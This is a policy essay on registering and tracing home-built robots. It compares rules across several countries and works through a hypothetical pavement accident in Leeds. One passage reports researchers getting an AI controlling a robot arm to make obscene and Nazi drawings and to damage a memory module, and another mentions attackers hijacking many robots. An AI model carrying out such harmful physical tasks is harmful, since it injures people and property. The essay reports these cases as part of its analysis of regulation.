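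There is no federal equivalent, and neither of two bills described by The Robot Report would make robots easier to trace. One would set up a commission on American competitiveness in robotics, and the other aims to keep federal agencies from obtaining humanoids from hostile countries. Reuters' *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots* (2026) reported similar plans by two senators in March.

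| Rule | Registration point | Who must act | Home-built robot for personal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, humanoid standard (2026) | Leaving the factory | Manufacturer | Covered on a literal reading, but without a known way to comply |
| China, draft rules for all robots | Leaving the factory | Manufacturer | Probably missed |
| EU Machinery Regulation | None, but documents and marking before first use | Anyone who builds a machine | Covered, but no registry |
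| EU AI Act database | Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into service | Provider of the system | Normally outside |
| Japan, small remote vehicles | Before use on public roads | User | Covered on public roads |
| South Korea, pavement robots | None, but a certificate before pavement use | Maker or operator | Only on pavements |
| Florida, delivery robots | None, but a marker on the robot | Operating company | Probably outside |
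| San Mateo County permits | Before commercial use | Business | Outside |

### Identifying the software

A serial number on a robot's frame identifies its body, but the robot's behaviour comes from its control policy, which the owner can replace by downloading another one. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifying the software by giving an ID to each instance, meaning one running copy of a system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with that instance could look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. Similarly, an aviation investigator can look up facts about one particular Boeing 747 as well as facts about all 747s. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where a system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

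Suppose a home-built robot runs a downloaded policy on Monday. On Tuesday it runs a version that its owner has trained further on 50 recordings of someone watering plants, and it knocks a flowerpot off a balcony onto a parked car. If the frame's number were in a registry, it would lead to the owner, which is all the driver needs to claim for the damage. But the number is the same on both days, so it would not show which software was running. An investigator would need an ID for Tuesday's version and a log of when it ran. The name of the original model alone could mislead, because the owner had changed the software since downloading it from the company.

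Chan and colleagues expect the organisation that runs an AI system to attach the ID. When a builder runs open weights on a computer at home, that job falls to the builder, so the ID again depends on someone volunteering. Other parties could create an incentive. A bank, for example, could refuse payments from AI agents without an ID. That would work less well for a robot that moves cups around a kitchen, since it may never deal with anyone who could refuse it.

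The earlier paper *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) considers people who run agents on their own equipment. Companies that supply their computing power or online tools could ask them for identification. This could cover a robot that relies on a rented server, but not one whose control policy runs on an onboard computer. The paper also warns that such measures could harm privacy and concentrate power in a few companies.

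Replacing hardware raises the same problem as replacing software. China's humanoid standard handles replacement parts by linking the code to the robot again, but Xinhua's account of the standard mentions no similar step for a new control policy. The relinking step also assumes that an authorised company does the repair. An owner who fits a new motor at home would break the link between the record and the robot, even if the robot came from a factory.

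### The case against registration

Few people seem to have written specifically against registering robots, perhaps because few governments have proposed it. Most of the arguments against it come from disputes over related ideas.

When the European Parliament's plans were still in draft, Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, the German engineering industry's association, told Reuters that a legal framework for electronic persons would be very bureaucratic and hold back robotics. In 2018 more than 150 experts argued in an open letter that the proposal for electronic persons overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. Neither objection was mainly about a register, and robots could be registered without any special legal status, as cars are.

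Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that serious harm will result. It would be hard to make that case against today's home-built robots, which are weak and clumsy. The best reply is that registration gets harder as people acquire more robots. Canada had to find millions of long guns that people already owned, whereas China began numbering humanoids when it had only tens of thousands. But this reply applies mostly to factory-made robots, because numbering those early does nothing to identify people who will later build their own.

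Privacy is a stronger objection for robots than it was for drones. Tyler Brennan, owner of the drone hobby shop RaceDayQuads, challenged Remote ID in court, arguing that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected his challenge in 2022, largely because people fly drones in the open, where they can't expect much privacy. A household robot works in bedrooms and kitchens, so that reasoning would not justify making it broadcast its position or report what it does.

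It is unclear how closely China's platform tracks robots. The website Live in the Future, which argues that the United States has neglected the subject, says the Chinese state knows where every registered robot is and how well it is working. But published descriptions of the code mention the manufacturer, model and production date, not live location. The "real-time" data chain that Xie wants would be closer to the website's description.

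In 2015 the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main American club for model flyers, argued that drone registration was an unnecessary burden on members who had flown safely for decades and already put their membership numbers on their aircraft. Robot builders have no comparable national club whose numbers could serve instead. Registration need not be much of a burden, since a form that asks for a name and an email address takes a few minutes. European home builders already have the much heavier duty of writing a risk assessment and technical file. For a robot like Menlo's Asimov 1, that could easily take longer than the 20 hours Menlo allows for assembly, and many builders probably don't know about this duty.

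## Which forms of registration could work for self-assembled robots?

Published proposals for regulating robots are mostly about manufacturers and delivery companies. Perlo and colleagues, for example, want national bodies to certify robots before public use and suggest auditing manufacturers and developers to enforce this. Such audits would hardly reach someone who builds one robot in a garage. There seem to be no data on how any such rule has worked for home-built robots, so applying the proposals to home builders means inferring from guns, drones, cars and radio.

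In a hypothetical case, an engineer in Leeds builds a 35-kilogram wheeled robot with one arm, using a frame he printed and parts he ordered online. He downloads an open-weights control policy, trains it further on his own recordings, and sends the robot to the corner shop while he stays at home. On the way back it swerves round a bin and knocks down a woman, who breaks her wrist. The robot stops, nobody comes for it, and the police take it away.

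Even without a registry, police have more evidence to trace a home-built robot than a ghost gun. The robot's computer may hold camera footage of the builder's front door or the name of his Wi-Fi network. A motor may have a serial number that a shop can match to an order. Neighbours may have seen the robot before. But the builder could have encrypted the storage, or the robot could have left the scene.

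The builder had probably broken the law before the accident. Lord Hendy (2025), a British transport minister, wrote that pavement robots are likely to count as motor vehicles, although no court has ruled on it. The Highways Act 1835 also bans "carriages" from pavements, according to Eastern Eye. *Delivery Services* (Lightwood, 2026), a ministerial answer, states that the government had not approved any pavement delivery robots by May 2026 and promises a new legal category for low-speed electric vehicles. Until that category exists, the builder cannot realistically register the robot, because a driverless trolley could hardly pass the test for kit cars.

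### A record at sale

If the engineer had bought a finished robot, police could read its number, ask the manufacturer which shop had sold it, and ask the shop for the buyer's name. With China's identity codes, they could trace it as far as the manufacturer. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the Chinese platform also holds each robot's software training history and data on joint wear, which could help explain an accident. But manufacturers supply the technical data, so the record may not cover a policy that the owner installed later.

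If someone builds a robot from loose parts, there is no robot sale to record, so investigators would learn nothing from sales records. They would learn more if the builder used a kit and the law treated the kit as a robot. The best evidence for such a rule comes from gun kits, since police in California recovered fewer ghost guns after regulators and lawyers took action against the companies selling kits.

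A sale record would have little effect on hobbyists beyond some loss of privacy. Sellers would do most of the work, and small kit companies may struggle with it. University laboratories would hardly be affected, because their purchasing departments already keep invoices.

As with guns, overall coverage could look excellent even if the registry missed every robot built from loose parts. The registry would also lose track of many robots after they were resold.

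### Key parts

California's barrel law regulates a part that is hard to make and has one main use. Robots have no obvious equivalent. Motors come closest, but a pair of SO-101 arms needs twelve, and the same motors are used in model vehicles and school projects. Registering twelve motors at $5 each, the fee the FAA once charged businesses per drone, would cost $60, about a third of the price of the motors.

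Small computers are another candidate for registration. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research institute RAND, recommends giving a robot only the hardware its job requires, because a robot without enough computing power to run a large AI model is less useful to an attacker. That advice works for a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner, but a home builder can run the model on a gaming PC and send commands to the robot over a wireless link. Limiting sales of small computers would therefore achieve little.

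Controls on parts have worked best when only a few companies made the part and it had few other uses, as with unfinished pistol frames. Many companies make robot parts, which have many other uses, and some builders can print their own actuators.

In the Leeds case, a parts registry might still help. Police could trace the buyer of a robot with a dozen motors if he bought even one of them new and left its number on. Without a registry, they could ask shops for the same information, but this would be slower, and a seller in Shenzhen might not answer. The registry's advantage seems small for a rule that would burden everyone who buys a motor, including the students and researchers who buy the most.

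### Design files and policy weights

In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) make the most careful case for controlling files. They argue that any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts. For high-risk files, they suggest requiring people to prove who they are and state what they want the files for, as gene synthesis companies commonly do with their customers. They would leave low-risk work alone because they think closing off robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging.

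One of their examples shows how hard the sorting would be. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, free software that controls small drones, to build drones that explode on impact, and hobbyists fly with the same software. A form asking about intended use would separate the two groups only if everyone answered honestly and never changed their plans.

Suppose that the website where the Leeds engineer got his policy had kept a list of names. Investigators would proceed roughly as follows:

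1. They copy the weights from the robot's computer.
2. They compute a hash, a short code derived from the contents of a file, and compare it with the hashes of published models.
3. The hashes don't match, because the engineer's extra training changed the weights. The investigators then compare the weights themselves, since a retrained copy usually stays fairly close to the original.
4. They identify the original model and ask the website who downloaded it.

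That might produce tens of thousands of names. Police could narrow the list to people living near the accident, but the engineer would be on it only if he had downloaded the model himself, and a friend could have given him a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that no current safeguard is reliable for open weights, because people can alter and share the weights without limit.

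Controlling robot policies would also miss software that nobody designed for robots. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), researchers connected GPT-6 Astra to a real robot arm through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and it carried out physical tasks. However, GPT-6 Astra runs on OpenAI's servers, so if the Leeds robot had used it, OpenAI would probably have had account records to give the police. Once a builder has downloaded a model's weights, running them on their own computer creates no such records.

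This option would probably burden researchers more than the other five. Open robotics depends on strangers downloading, testing and changing each other's work, and some students would have trouble proving their identity to a foreign website.

### An operator licence

Amateur radio is the best evidence for licensing. The FCC tested the people who used home-made transmitters, so it never had to decide which transmitters were dangerous. Licensing robot users would likewise avoid having to define a robot's essential part.

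The licence alone would not solve the Leeds case, because police would have a long list of licence holders and nothing linking the robot to any of them. If the law also required the robot to carry its operator's number, as British drones must, they could find the engineer at once. Without that number, they would have to find him another way, and the licence would then show only whether he had passed a test.

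It is also unclear who operates a robot that makes its own decisions. Perlo and colleagues report that European drone law requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every flight, even when the drone navigates by itself. A robot law could put the same duty on whoever sends the robot out. *Robot-Friendly Cities* (2019) suggests instead that people might need a licence for each robot pet they take out in public, which would be closer to a dog licence than to a driving licence.

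A licence test is unlikely to identify the people who will cause accidents. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (McLachlan, 2022) quotes a 1982 Australian parliamentary committee, which concluded that no existing test could exclude drivers likely to crash without also excluding very large numbers of safe drivers. Examiners know far less about robot accidents than they did about car crashes in 1982, so the main benefit of a robot licence would be education.

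A free online test like the one for British drone flyers would take a hobbyist an evening at most. Where dozens of university students handle robots, the law could make one licensed supervisor responsible for them, as radio amateurs are responsible for guests who use their stations. A bigger difficulty is that people whose robots never leave the workshop would gain nothing from a licence, whereas radio amateurs gain frequencies and people to talk to. Many robot builders would therefore not bother to get one, as many Citizens Band radio users did not.

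### Registration or a broadcast in public places

In 2020, the trade association Silicon Valley Robotics published a proposal on Robohub for licence plates on robots in public spaces and a database of their owners and operators. Perlo and colleagues suggest remote identification like that for drones. Vermeer and colleagues list several possible policies, including a beacon that transmits a robot's location and status. None of these proposals sets out a procedure for home builders.

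If the engineer had registered, this option would give police the quickest answer, because an officer could read the number on the robot and look up the engineer's name and address. As with cars and aircraft, builders would have more reason to register if other people were likely to notice a missing number.

A home-made robot on a pavement is so unusual today that somebody would probably film it. If delivery robots become common on streets, passers-by may stop looking for registration numbers, much as they ignore overpowered electric bicycles.

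The law also has to give builders a workable way to register. If Britain writes its new vehicle category only for companies that can get a whole model approved, people who build their own robots will have no way to register them, like the owners of private electric scooters. A full inspection of each robot, as for kit cars, would be expensive for a machine worth a few hundred pounds. A single number covering all of one person's robots would be cheaper, and would suit laboratories that rebuild their prototypes every week.

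A broadcast would help mainly if the robot left the scene before anyone read its plate. But home builders might not fit a transmitter, and DroneXL (2026) lists home-built drones among those that don't broadcast. Police can look up a drone's number more easily than in 2024. According to GAO, the FAA showed in January 2026 that it had developed a tool called DiSCVR that lets authorised users retrieve registration details.

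*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposes a way to prevent false registration numbers. Each autonomous robot would have a legal custodian on an official register and a secret digital key inside a tamper-resistant chip. The robot would sign its messages with this key, and anyone could check the signature using a matching public key in the register. Nobody without the secret key could produce a valid signature, but each message would also need to include the time, or someone could record it and replay it later.

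Signatures would make it much harder to copy another robot's registration, as criminals do with cloned car plates, but they would not make a home builder install the signing chip.

### Liability and insurance

The woman in Leeds presumably cares less about records than about who will pay for her injury. People hurt by company robots generally know whom to ask for compensation. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that an Arizona woman sued a food delivery company after its robots allegedly struck her repeatedly, and that a New Jersey cyclist said he planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a collision. UnHerd reports that Starship, the robot operator in the Arizona case, offered the woman its insurance details and takeaway discount codes.

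The engineer could be just as liable, but the woman can't sue him until somebody finds him, and liability rules alone wouldn't help investigators identify him. Insurance might help indirectly, because a builder who knows an insurer will pay has less reason to abandon the robot and keep quiet.

Once police have found the Leeds engineer, the fact that he built the robot himself makes it easier to decide who is liable. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated car is strictly liable for injuries, so the victim need not prove carelessness. Perlo and colleagues object that this ignores the roles of the manufacturer, the software updater and the operator. The engineer did nearly all of those jobs himself, so a keeper rule would suit his robot better than one built by a company.

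The main other candidate is the developer of the original policy. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim in the EU would probably have no claim under it against a student who published the weights as a hobby, but would have a more arguable claim against a company that gives away a model to promote its paid products.

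Insurance may be difficult to get. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that standard car, property and liability policies usually don't cover risks from robots, although insurers are starting to change that. Household policies commonly exclude motor vehicles, so if a court agreed with Hendy, the engineer's home insurance might not pay.

The price of insurance for hobbyists is unknown because there is almost no history of claims. If one robot in 1,000 caused a £20,000 claim each year, insurers would have to charge an average of £20 a year per robot, plus their own costs. An insurer with no data might charge far more or refuse to provide cover.

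Recording what the robot did would help settle a claim. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) drafts a framework for investigating accidents with social robots as rigorously as air and rail accidents. Perlo and colleagues want future standards to require "black boxes" that store a robot's sensor input, and if possible its reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. A home builder could do much of this with free software and a memory card. Perlo and colleagues warn that the recordings create a privacy risk, because they could also capture whoever was in the room.

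### Indoor robots and deliberate harm

The table shows what investigators might learn under each option in the Leeds case, and in two others. In one, a home-built robot that never goes outside falls on a visiting plumber. In the other, somebody builds a robot to attack people.

| Option | Pavement, builder absent | Indoors only | Built to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record at sale | Nothing, unless he used a kit that the law covers | Nothing new about the owner | First buyer of a kit, if the number is still on it |
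| Key parts | Names of people who bought some of the motors | Nothing new about the owner | The same, unless the builder used printed, stolen or second-hand parts |
| Files and weights | The original model and a long list of names | The original model | The same list, unless the builder got a copy from someone else |
| Operator licence | His name, if the robot carries his number | Whether the owner passed a test | Probably nothing |
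| Public registration | His name and address, if he registered | Nothing, as the duty does not apply | Probably nothing |
| Liability and insurance | Nothing, unless he comes forward | Whether there is a policy to pay the plumber | Nothing |

If a robot falls on a plumber in someone's home, the plumber already knows whose house it is. A log would be more useful than a registry, because it could record which software version the robot was running and help show why it fell. Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews argue in *Make Room for Robots*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that product safety and liability law already covers robots in private interiors. That is less true of home-built robots, because there may be no company that sold the product, but the plumber could still sue the owner for negligence.

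None of the six options does much against someone planning an attack. Vermeer and colleagues concede that a ban on dangerous robots would be hard to enforce against people who deliberately build them. Requiring robots to carry a number in public would at least let police stop an unmarked robot before it did anything, just as California's law lets them act on an unnumbered gun. This would work only if most harmless robots were marked.

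Registration is more likely to influence people who are careless or curious. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a range of misuse, with users who try mildly unsafe requests without meaning any harm at one end. These users may hesitate if the robot is registered in their name.

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about a different threat, in which an attacker takes control of many robots that belong to other people. A registry would then lead police to an innocent owner. But officials could use it to warn registered builders about a security flaw, which would be valuable because a home-built robot has no manufacturer to do so.

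### Where the comparison with earlier hardware breaks down

Someone has to hold a gun or drive an ordinary car, so witnesses can describe that person and police can arrest them. People fly drones from a distance, and finding the operator is one of the biggest problems for police, according to GAO. A robot could be operating while its owner is asleep a mile away, leaving an officer who stops it with nobody to question. A number on the machine therefore matters more for a robot than for a car with a driver.

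Software is a larger difference. A kit car that passes inspection will behave much the same a year later unless someone rebuilds it, but a robot's owner can install a new control policy the day after a test. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the original manufacturer is still at fault when a new model runs on old hardware, and leave the answer to lawmakers. Vermeer and colleagues fear that capable robots could be "one software update or hack away" from serious harm.

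The nearest precedent is software-defined radio, which weakened equipment approval more than it weakened amateur licensing. By analogy, rules that apply to a responsible person or to use in public should remain more effective after a software change than a certificate for one tested version of a robot. No government has tested this on home-built robots.

A robot's size is an incomplete guide to its danger, because the same body can be harmless with one control policy and destructive with another. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, researchers asked an AI controlling a robot arm to make obscene and Nazi drawings, and to wipe an object with a wet tissue when the object was a bare computer memory module. They ran each of the five tasks only once, but the failures seen in simulation recurred, including physical damage. A rule based on weight or strength would have treated the arm as safe.

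Physical limits on weight and speed are still useful against collisions, whatever software a robot runs. A moving robot's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. The 35-kilogram Leeds robot would carry about 49 joules at 6 kilometres an hour, Japan's limit for small remotely operated vehicles. A 500-kilogram robot at 15 kilometres an hour, the most that South Korea allows on pavements, would carry about 4,300 joules, nearly 90 times as much. A law could therefore exempt light, slow robots, as drone rules exempt light drones. The exemption would work only if the motors could not exceed the speed limit, since a home builder can remove a limit set in software. It would also not stop a light robot from filming through windows.

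Robot policies also differ from gun files in what a copy can do. A gun file is harmless until someone makes a gun from it, and that gun can carry a number. A policy controls the robot directly, and a thousand robots can run identical copies of it. Liu worries that a few companies could control robot software remotely while the accidents and job losses happen elsewhere. Open weights pose a different problem, because a developer can't change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

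### The case for doing nothing yet

The injuries in Arizona and New Jersey involved robots run by companies, as did the complaints in Chicago. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robot programme, and over a quarter of them sent in incident reports. Petition signers are not a representative sample, but there is no comparable record of complaints about home-built robots.

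Useful home-built humanoids may also be a long way off. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED (*San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*) that robots able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away. He says today's language models have 100,000 years' worth of data behind them, while humanoids have about one year's worth. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also says that the speed of progress will depend on good training data. Goldberg's forecast is uncertain because general AI models have begun to control robot arms. A robot also doesn't need skilful hands to knock someone down. Still, there is probably time to see what goes wrong before writing detailed rules.

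Moe and Andrews advise cities to use their existing laws and look for gaps before inventing new ones. Office buildings adopted automatic heating, lighting and security systems from the 1970s without a special law, because building codes, insurance and fire inspections already applied. Legislators have also made costly mistakes by moving early, as when Canada spent heavily on a long-gun registry and then abolished it. Even Vermeer and colleagues, who want governments to act now, found few if any comprehensive restrictions that would not hurt the economy.

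According to Liu, the EU has postponed until August 2028 its requirements for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Liu argues against waiting because a new technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully understands its effects and hard to control once it is everywhere. This is persuasive for factory-made robots, because companies can cheaply add a number or a recorder while designing them. It is weaker for a duty to register home-built robots when they are taken out in public. A government could introduce that duty five years from now without finding every existing robot, since owners would register the next time they wanted to use one in public.

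Waiting would lose information about early accidents that would be hard to reconstruct later. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for standardised incident reports, and Righetti and Boulanin want real cases of misuse documented. Neither proposal requires a registry. Reports should record whether the robot was home-built and which software it was running, because American police reports on home-made guns became much harder to interpret once ATF counted conversion devices as home-made guns.
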